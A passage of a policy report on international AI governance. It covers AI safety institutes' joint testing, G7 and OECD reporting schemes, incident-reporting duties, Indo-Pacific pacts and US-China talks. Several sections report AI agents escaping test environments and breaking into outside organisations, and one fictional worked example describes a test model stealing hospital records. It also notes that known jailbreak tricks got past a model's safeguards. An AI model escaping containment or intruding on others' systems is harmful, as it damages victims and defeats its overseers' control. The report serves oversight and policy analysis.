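AI safety institutes test AI models, and since 2024 they have compared their methods through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. None of the UN bodies tests models. Governments share warnings much less reliably than they share testing methods. When a model causes harm outside the developer's country, the people affected mostly depend on the developer to tell them.

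### What an institute does with a model

An evaluation starts with a question, such as whether a model could help a novice break into a company's network. The testers choose relevant tasks, give the model the tools an attacker would have, run it many times and score the results. The hardest part is elicitation, getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails once with a poor prompt may succeed with better tools and ten attempts, so a tester who stops too early can report that a dangerous model is safe.

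Testers need more access than an ordinary customer account provides. They need the model before its release, while the developer can still change its plans, and preferably without the public version's safeguards. Anthropic removes its usual filters and monitoring for its own cybersecurity tests to measure what the underlying model can do, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Removing safeguards makes the testing itself risky. Anthropic's models reached the internet through an outside evaluation company's test environment, and neither company had noticed the open connection. A government institute that tests the same abilities needs to contain models at least as well as a developer does.

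Most institutes cannot require developers to give them access to models. The British institute, for example, relies on voluntary agreements. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which has powers to require access under the AI Act. An advantage of voluntary access is that a company may be more open with a tester that cannot fine it. But the company decides how much time the testers get and which version they see, and an institute that complains in public may not get the next model.

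### The Network and its new name

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026, so China and India were still not members. The United States was the first chair. At the launch, members and private funders pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but this was not a budget for the Network.

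Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, made Britain the coordinator and dropped "safety" from the network's name, a change MLex highlighted in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Two leading members had already dropped the word from their own institutes' names earlier in 2025, when Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the United States' became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

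The institutes' work probably changed less than the name, since they had focused on testing methods from the start. But the founders had wanted "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", and a group that exists to improve measurement has less reason to discuss how governments should respond to alarming results.

### What the joint tests taught

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a small pilot before the San Francisco meeting. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a proof of concept. The teams tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts that were missing from a text it had been given. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results, which matters if governments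 ever want to use a test score as a legal threshold.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

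The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the differences varied with the type of harm. The institutes used both human reviewers and an AI model to grade the answers, and the two did not always agree. If an AI grader misreads a polite refusal in Telugu as a harmful answer, the tested model looks less safe than it is, and the opposite mistake hides a real weakness. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture and clearer instructions for the human graders.

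In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *International joint testing exercise*. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and that Britain led the work on cybersecurity, which the EU's AI Office helped to run. The participants used both open-weight and closed models but were mainly interested in how to run such tests, so the exercise does not show which model is safest.

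The United States is not named as a participant in the second or third exercise. Its institute is closest to most frontier developers, so shared methods are less valuable if it does not use them.

The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators as well as governments. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice, which is to define what the test is for, keep model settings and scoring criteria comparable, work on elicitation, and keep proper logs. Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should publish as much of their method as possible but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test.

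All this is sensible, but it took the Network twenty months, and the guidance came out in the same month as the news that agents had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Members plan to focus on agents next, but they have no duty to test a given model or to tell one another what they find.

### The American and British test of Claude

Two institutes can work together more closely than ten. In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding to develop common methods, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. That autumn they went further and tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to give the American institute early access.

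The institutes examined biology, cybersecurity, software development and the strength of the safeguards. Their cybersecurity results show why comparing tests is difficult. On the American institute's hacking tasks, the new model succeeded 32.5% of the time, slightly less than the 35% of the best older model tested. On the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, it succeeded 36% of the time, against 29% for the best older model. The two governments could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model was an advance because the tasks differed.

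The American institute also found that publicly known tricks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. Neither institute could have delayed the release on these grounds. Both described their findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. A joint test like this can warn a developer of a problem early and give governments a second opinion, but it does not determine whether a model may be released.

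### The Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, instead has companies describe their own practices. It started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 and issued a voluntary code of conduct that October. The code lists 11 actions for developers, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and developing technical standards. The OECD followed up in February 2025 with a questionnaire of 39 questions, which companies answer in their own words.

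Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published another 35 reports, including new ones from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten of the 35 came from France, up from none the year before, probably because France held the G7 presidency and promoted the scheme. A preparatory school in South Korea has reported twice. Meta and xAI did not take part in the first round. Mistral had not reported by the end of November, although the OECD (2026) lists it among the organisations that pledged in May to do so.

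In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues studied the first 24 reports and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. They found that reporting helped some companies spot gaps and settle who was responsible for what, but that outsiders got less from it. The reports are hard to compare because thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Anthropic's first-round report at 10 pages and Microsoft's at 60.

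Many of the questions amount to "Does your organisation do X?", which makes it easy to answer with a yes and a general description. Companies tended to say they had a privacy policy but gave little detail about what it involved. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues also found that large developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own published documents instead.

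Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, officials confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. They may remove a company from the scheme's webpage if its conduct turns out not to match its report, though somebody else would have to discover the mismatch. The second version of the questionnaire, launched in May 2026, has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that use them. This should make the reports easier to compare, but it does not make them more reliable.

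### What the G7 decided at Evian

Access to American models overshadowed the G7 leaders' meeting in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) recounts that three days before the meeting, the American restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had led Anthropic to shut down both models worldwide without notice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders, the first time AI chief executives had done so.

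The G7 leaders made modest decisions in their *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI further, and the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practices "as appropriate". They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. They set no deadline. Bitter reports that they also agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing models, which would be a larger step if implemented.

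They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. This could help with safety, since a government cannot test a model it is not allowed to use. It would also let the US government decide which countries count as trusted.

The G7 digital ministers, who had met in Paris on 29 May, had the most practical plan. They intended to bring members of the Network together with the OECD to make risk assessments easier to compare. This could connect companies' reports about themselves with government testers' findings, a link the Hiroshima Process currently lacks.

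### Who hears about an accident?

There is no general international duty to report a serious AI incident to the countries it affects. The existing duties come from regional and state laws, which require companies to report to their regulators.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to also send the reports to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance is useful because a company that expects a fine for every report will look for reasons not to file.

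California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it excludes many other incidents. An official told a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Lawyers at LawAI thought it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

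Even a report that reaches California might not be shared further. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also agreed to share information privately about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed. Members can use the agreement to warn rival developers, but it does not help a hospital or a foreign ministry outside the group.

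The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It relies on news coverage, so it cannot give early warning of an incident that a company has kept secret. The OECD's entry on Anthropic's breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-generated summary with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have promised their own alert system.

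### A worked example

Suppose a fictional San Francisco company, Tallow AI, is testing an unreleased model. The model gets onto the internet through a badly configured connection, breaks into a hospital software firm in Lyon and copies patient records. Tallow's staff discover this on Monday 1 March 2027, but the firm in Lyon hasn't noticed.

| Who would tell whom | Is there a duty? |
|---|---|
| Tallow to the firm in Lyon | None in the AI laws described here, although other laws may give Tallow reasons to do so |
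| Tallow to the EU's AI Office | Yes, without undue delay, if the incident counts as serious and the AI Act covers the model while it is still in testing, which is disputed |
| Tallow to California | Within 15 days, but only if the incident meets the state's definition |
| The firm in Lyon to the French data protection authority | Normally within 72 hours of becoming aware that personal data has leaked |
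| The US government to the French government | None under any AI agreement described so far |
| One AI safety institute to another | None |

The clearest deadline applies to the firm in Lyon, which does not know that anything has happened. Tallow, which knows everything, has the weakest duty to tell the victim. Future thefts are one concern if Tallow waits until Friday, but the hospitals will also have spent four more days using passwords that a machine has copied.

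This is close to what happened in 2026. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it went public on 30 July. Hugging Face detected its attackers but waited about ten days for OpenAI to confirm whose models they were, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. By 1 August the European Commission was in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported, but the incidents were already public.

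If the victim were in Nairobi, the French deadline would not apply and the AI Office would have less reason to get involved. Kenya belongs to the Network, but membership would not entitle it to a warning.

Suppose that Tallow's model reaches the firm's login page and stops. Nobody is harmed, so probably no reporting duty applies, yet the same faulty connection could exist at every other developer that uses the same testing contractor. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and treats near misses as one of the main design choices, along with who receives the reports and whether reporting is compulsory. A fairly small rule would mostly address Tallow's case. It would require a developer that finds its model in someone else's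 systems to tell the owner and the owner's national cybersecurity agency within a day or two, even if the developer hasn't finished its own investigation.

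## What have Indo-Pacific partnerships agreed?

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia take part in the Network's joint testing. The other AI agreements in the Indo-Pacific mostly aim to increase the use of AI and secure the supply of chips. None of the main ones requires a developer to test a frontier model or a government to warn its neighbours about an accident.

### Why the region matters

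Frontier AI runs on hardware from East Asia. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory used with these processors. Japanese firms supply much of the equipment and many of the chemicals that chip factories need. Governments that wanted to limit or track compute would need help from these suppliers.

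The region also has many AI users. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. Many people in the region write in languages other than English, and safeguards may work less well in those languages.

Japan, South Korea and Australia rely on the United States for their defence, but China is the largest trading partner of all three. Most Southeast Asian governments deal with both powers and would rather not choose between them. They have good reason to want common rules, but also to avoid any text that Washington or Beijing would see as hostile.

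| Group | Members | Main texts or projects on AI | Legal force | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | 11 Southeast Asian states | Guide (2024), extension to generative AI (2025), AI safety network (2025) | None; a separate digital economy agreement is meant to be binding | Recommendations on testing and incident reporting |
| APEC | 21 economies, including the United States, China and Taiwan | AI initiative (2025), Shenzhen leaders' text (2026) | None | General concern about scams and deliberate misuse |
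| Quad | Australia, India, Japan, United States | Technology principles (2021), joint research | None | A general principle of safe design |
| AUKUS | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Military trials | None for AI | None for civilian models |
| Technology deals | United States with Japan, and with South Korea | Two memoranda (2025) | None | Cooperation between testing institutes |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Founding declaration (2025), AI declaration and San Francisco Declaration (2026) | None | Protection of technology against theft and hostile control |

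### ASEAN's guides and its safety network

The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued the voluntary *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. ASEAN decides by consensus and its members avoid interfering in one another's affairs, so it rarely makes a rule that any member would find hard to follow. In 2023, Reuters reported that EU officials had toured Asia to encourage governments to copy the AI Act, with little success.

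The guide is for organisations that build or use AI. Its most practical part is a method for deciding how closely a person should supervise a system. An organisation estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. If both are low, as with film recommendations, the system can run by itself. If a mistake could be serious, as in medical diagnosis, a person should make the final decision.

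This works reasonably well for a hospital that knows what its system is for, but a frontier developer can't make these estimates as easily because it doesn't know all the ways people will use a general-purpose model. The guide also excludes military uses and mostly concerns older kinds of AI.

In January 2025, ASEAN ministers added an extension on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It describes risks such as false answers, deepfakes and leaks of private data, and recommends that governments develop incident reporting, independent testing and research on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). No other ASEAN text comes as close to addressing frontier AI safety. But the ministers set no deadline, so a member that never sets up a reporting system would not be breaking a commitment.

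At a summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, ASEAN's leaders agreed to create an ASEAN AI Safety Network, with Malaysia as its host. It is separate from the Network that runs the joint tests, whose only Southeast Asian member is Singapore. The ASEAN network has no power to demand access to advanced AI models. It is meant to share knowledge and train officials, which is probably the right place to start, since most member countries have few people who could evaluate such a model.

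ASEAN is also negotiating a treaty, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement. Negotiators announced in October 2025 that they had settled most of it and hoped to sign in 2026. It mainly covers digital trade, such as electronic payments and data flows, and treats AI as a subject for cooperation.

An older treaty, the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, shows how little such a provision may require. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed it in 2020, and South Korea joined later. The parties "shall endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI. The invented Northport Pact uses the same weak verb.

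Digital trade agreements can be much firmer when they protect companies. Under their 2020 digital economy agreement, Australia and Singapore may not require access to a program's source code as a condition of selling it, although a regulator can still demand the code for a specific investigation. It is unclear whether this rule also protects a model's weights. A government that wanted to inspect every frontier model before release would have to check that its trade agreements allowed this.

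### APEC, where the United States and China both belong

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is the only group in the table that includes both the United States and China. Taiwan is also a member, under the name Chinese Taipei, which is one reason APEC calls its members "economies" instead of "countries". India is not a member.

APEC's leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 at their 2025 summit in South Korea. They encourage members to review their readiness for AI, exchange policies and attract investment in data centres and power grids. The reviews and exchanges are voluntary. The most concrete item is an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and sharing information, which South Korea alone will fund and run.

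Two APEC working groups are to review progress every year, with a final review in 2030. This is better follow-up than the AI summits arranged, but the working groups will mostly be checking how widely members use AI. The leaders do not mention safety, risk or frontier AI. Business Recorder reported that the summit's declarations did not mention AI regulation.

China hosted APEC in 2026 and put AI on the agenda throughout the year. Digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became public. In their statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers acknowledged the risks of data breaches, online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI", and were most worried about scams. They encouraged members to share good practice voluntarily and to support open-source projects with strong security, while accepting that members have different AI policies.

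A larger forum of officials, companies and researchers issued its own statement the next day. Its first priority, according to APEC (2026), was "promoting the secure development and deployment of AI". An English version on the website of Webull, an online broker, uses "safe" instead of "secure". The Chinese word *anquan* means both, so the difference may come from translation. It matters in English because a model can be secure against theft and still be unsafe to run. Although companies were still building more powerful models, APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants thought the next challenge was putting models to use rather than making them more powerful.

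Before APEC leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, announced an "important consensus" on AI. Members had discussed topics including safe deployment and responsible use, according to *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Stan (2026) pointed out in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* that Chen gave no details of what they had agreed.

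The leaders' text, adopted on 19 November, shows that the consensus was limited. APEC (2026) published it as the 2026 Leaders' Declaration, and Xinhua as the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026). In the Chinese version, 中国网's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), the leaders reaffirm that APEC's cooperation is voluntary, non-binding and based on consensus. They welcome the AI initiative, support a responsible approach to new technologies, and encourage members to deal with data leaks, online fraud and the deliberate misuse of AI. They also adopted a separate statement on technology and jobs, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026).

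The word "deliberate" excludes much of what went wrong that year. An agent can break into a foreign company during a test without anyone deliberately misusing it. The leaders did not mention loss of control, although the United States and China had both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions it.

APEC is an economic forum and was never likely to write safety rules. According to the Associated Press' *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), it has kept its members talking through wars and trade disputes. Even so, the talks between Xi, Trump and Putin overshadowed this summit. Any member can block a text, and two members are competing to lead in AI, so APEC will struggle to go beyond subjects on which everyone agrees, such as online scams.

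### The Quad and AUKUS

The Quad and AUKUS appear on many lists of AI partnerships, but neither makes rules for frontier developers.

The Quad is a diplomatic partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. Its leaders adopted principles on technology in 2021, one of which is that developers should build in safety and security from the start. Most of its work on AI since then has been on joint projects and technical standards. In one project, AI-ENGAGE, the four governments fund research on using AI, robotics and sensors to help farmers. The project may well raise harvests, but it does not address how a company should test a model. The standards work has more potential, because a technical standard can later become part of a law.

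AUKUS is a defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, for which the three governments have concluded a treaty on nuclear propulsion. Its AI work is part of a second strand, which covers advanced military technology. At a trial in Britain in 2023, the partners used shared AI models on a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles to find and track targets. They retrained some of the models during flight and exchanged them between countries.

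Engineers in such a trial care whether a model is reliable, because a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank is useless. But they are trying to make a particular military system work, and the results are mostly secret. All three governments have also endorsed a 2023 American-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which is not part of AUKUS. Better military cooperation could even make an agreement on frontier AI harder to reach, if China concludes that the partners mainly want to use AI against it.

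### Technology deals and the export programme

The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Japan on 28 October 2025 and one with South Korea the next day. Both are memoranda without legal force. They cover AI and other fields, such as quantum computing, fusion and space. On AI, the governments intend to promote policies that favour innovation, export American and allied technology together, and protect sensitive technology from rivals.

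Under the memoranda's one useful safety provision, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is to work with the Japanese and South Korean institutes on measuring advanced models and developing standards. This could partly make up for the apparent American absence from the Network's later joint tests. But the governments set no minimum number of tests and did not promise to share the results.

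President Trump created the American AI exports programme by executive order in July 2025, so it is a US policy, not an international agreement. Groups of American companies propose packages that include chips, data systems, models and applications, and the government helps chosen groups win foreign customers, for example with loans. Each package must include measures to secure the models. These protect buyers from hackers, but the order doesn't require sellers to show that their models are free of dangerous abilities.

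The programme could still affect safety by making governments dependent on American suppliers. A government whose hospitals and ministries run on an American package has less freedom to set conditions that its supplier dislikes. It also has to trust that access will continue, which was harder after the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In principle, a large buyer could use its purchase to ask for test results. Japan, South Korea and India might be big enough to get them, and they would have more influence if they asked together.

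### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), an American think tank. India joined during the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The EU signed that June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). ITIF (2026), a technology policy institute in Washington, counted 25 signatories by August.

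Taiwan, which makes the most important chips, has been a guest rather than a full participant, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. The initiative now has members outside the region, but its Asian members provide much of its industrial capacity.

One of its practical projects is a "Pax Pass" for members that ship valuable AI products through Panama. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, announced it at a meeting in Washington in June 2026, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

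Nearly three dozen countries also signed a declaration on AI policy that month. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. They can still pass strict laws, but American officials and companies can now cite the declaration when a signatory tries to do so. The declaration may therefore affect safety rules more than any other part of the initiative.

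The newest text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, signed by the first seven members as well as Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes it as a common framework for protecting the supply chain of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for all AI.

The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how, whose theft could give a hostile government a military advantage. They also agreed to protect infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and communications networks, whose disruption could cut off essential services. They called for stronger enforcement of their national rules on both. They also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and AI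 security and resilience.

Sensitive software could plausibly include the weights of a frontier model, and protecting those better could help prevent misuse by making them harder for criminals and hostile states to steal. It would not help with a model that its own developer cannot control. The working group on security and resilience could take up that problem, but the declaration does not require it to. As far as the published account shows, the signatories set no common test for models and no duty to report an accident.

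China objected strongly. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but the members do choose whom to trust, and they openly say they want to depend less on suppliers outside the group.

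### How rules at home limit common ones

Five of the region's most active governments regulate AI in quite different ways.

| Country | Approach | What it means for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025 | A general duty to cooperate with the government; no fines |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Risk assessment and management for the largest models; modest fines |
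| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks, testing tools and laws on particular harms | Advice, not a general licensing or testing duty |
| Australia | Plan of December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws, with a new AI safety institute | No special duties under that plan |
| India | Guidelines of November 2025, on top of existing laws | No general AI law under those guidelines |

South Korea's law comes closest to a frontier safety rule. Its strictest duties apply to advanced models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company must identify and reduce such a model's risks throughout its life and have a system for responding to accidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size would barely affect a frontier developer,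 though the developer might care about its reputation in South Korea.

Japan chose a lighter law. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, and it relies on companies' wish to avoid public criticism. Australia moved in the same direction. It proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024 but dropped the idea of a separate law in its December 2025 plan.

If the five governments wanted a shared duty to assess the risks of every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, South Korea could accept it with little change to its law. Japan would need an enforcement power that its parliament left out of its law, and Australia would have to return to an approach it had just abandoned. Singapore and India would have to replace advice with binding rules. Any agreement that all five could sign now would probably be voluntary, like most of their existing ones.

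Agreeing on methods is easier, because governments can use the same test for whether a model helps people make a pathogen whether or not they impose fines. Vietnam, which passed a broad AI law in December 2025, could use it too. If more governments later legislate, they will at least be able to compare results.

### What a small state can do: Singapore

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer, yet it takes part in almost every forum described here apart from the Quad and AUKUS. It also signed the Seoul leaders' declaration and leads joint tests in the Network.

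Singapore's influence comes partly from writing documents early. It published a model framework for AI governance in 2019, and ASEAN's guide follows it closely, including the method for deciding how much human supervision a system needs. Singapore published a model framework for generative AI in 2024, and ASEAN's 2025 extension of its guide covers the same nine policy areas. Governments with few specialists are often glad to adapt an existing text.

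Singapore also makes tools that companies can use in more than one country. Its AI Verify software, released in 2022, helps companies check their AI systems against common principles. In 2023, Singapore and the United States published a comparison of AI Verify with the American framework for managing AI risks, so companies that follow one can see what the other requires.

Singapore's most important contribution to frontier safety is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They worked from the International AI Safety Report and tried to agree on what researchers should study next.

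They sorted the research into three areas. Risk assessment covers measuring what a model can do and how much harm could follow. Development covers specifying what people want from a system, designing it to do that and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves, including systems that might try to avoid being switched off. Work in each area may catch problems that the others miss.

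The participants argued that even rivals can gain from sharing some of this work. Aircraft makers compete for customers, but all suffer when people become afraid to fly. Similarly, American and Chinese developers could both benefit from a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers. The argument is weaker where safety research also makes models more capable, because sharing it could help a competitor.

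The participants agreed on research questions, not on limits for companies, and governments did not sign the document, so calling it a consensus may overstate what it achieved. Still, the meeting brought American companies and Chinese scientists together to discuss loss of control, a subject the APEC texts do not cover.

Singapore's position does have drawbacks. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, and four days later it joined China in adopting the Shenzhen text. It has also taken its own proposal to the UN. So far neither Washington nor Beijing has forced it to give up one forum for another, but it has to choose subjects that both can tolerate. It also cannot make a foreign developer hand over a model. Being active in every forum gave Singapore no right to keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the United States cut off foreign users.

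### Stepping stones or rival blocs?

Supporters of regional groups see them as a step towards global rules. A few governments can try out an idea without waiting for nearly 200 others, and the rest can copy it if it works. Singapore's framework became ASEAN's guide in this way. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement began with three small countries, and China has since applied to join. In arms control, Latin American states agreed to ban nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, a year before the global treaty against their spread opened for signature.

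But Latin American governments started with a definite ban, and the Indo-Pacific groups have no comparable rule on frontier AI for wider agreements to adopt. The practices these groups have spread, such as assessing risks before using a system, are useful mainly to organisations that buy AI. ASEAN's recommendation on incident reporting is more promising. If ASEAN's eleven members built a common system, other regions could join it, and foreign developers could send warnings to one place instead of eleven.

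The opposing view is that these groups are dividing the world into technology blocs. The American-led Pax Silica initiative gives this view some support, as the Elcano Royal Institute describes its purpose as setting a political and material perimeter. China has founded a separate group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Within ASEAN, Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, while Indonesia and Laos signed the Chinese-led organization's founding agreement. If the two sides adopted different standards for chips, models and testing, it would be harder to write a common safety rule and check compliance with it.

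The blocs are not closed, though. Five of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration also belong to APEC, as does China. The EU joined Pax Silica while keeping the strictest AI law of any major market, so members can evidently still regulate AI. Rival blocs can also make safety agreements with each other. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for decades, but the two superpowers still negotiated limits on nuclear weapons because each feared the other's weapons and could count many of them by satellite.

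On present evidence, the bloc view describes the supply of AI better than it describes AI safety, because there are hardly any regional safety rules. Pax Silica may also prove useful for safety, though its founders did not intend this. Its members include most of the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, and they are already learning to coordinate. If they wanted to track where large numbers of AI chips go, or make buyers promise to report accidents, few other groups would be as well placed. But the United States would have to want such a rule, and the AI declaration it promoted in June 2026 suggests that it does not.

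## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials should discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and that each government should be able to warn the other about AI incidents. None of these agreements is a treaty. The two governments issued separate statements about each agreement, so they have no joint text to consult if they disagree about what they meant.

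### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Their top diplomats, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, later confirmed the plan at a meeting in Beijing, according to VOV World's *China US reach five point consensus following Wang Blinken meeting*. Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

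The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which treated the talks as a specialised discussion of risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had complained about American restrictions on China's technology industry. The talks produced no joint statement and no date for a second round. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

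They did make one commitment in that time, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is easy to keep, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. It is also narrow, because it covers the decision to launch but not the warning systems and analysis that inform it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An officer who had learned to trust an AI system might have believed the report, even though a human would still have controlled the decision to launch. The risk is growing, because AI is already moving into nuclear decision-making, as Xiao (2026) wrote in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*. Neither government can inspect the other's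 command systems to find out how far this has gone.

### Trade negotiators take over, 2026

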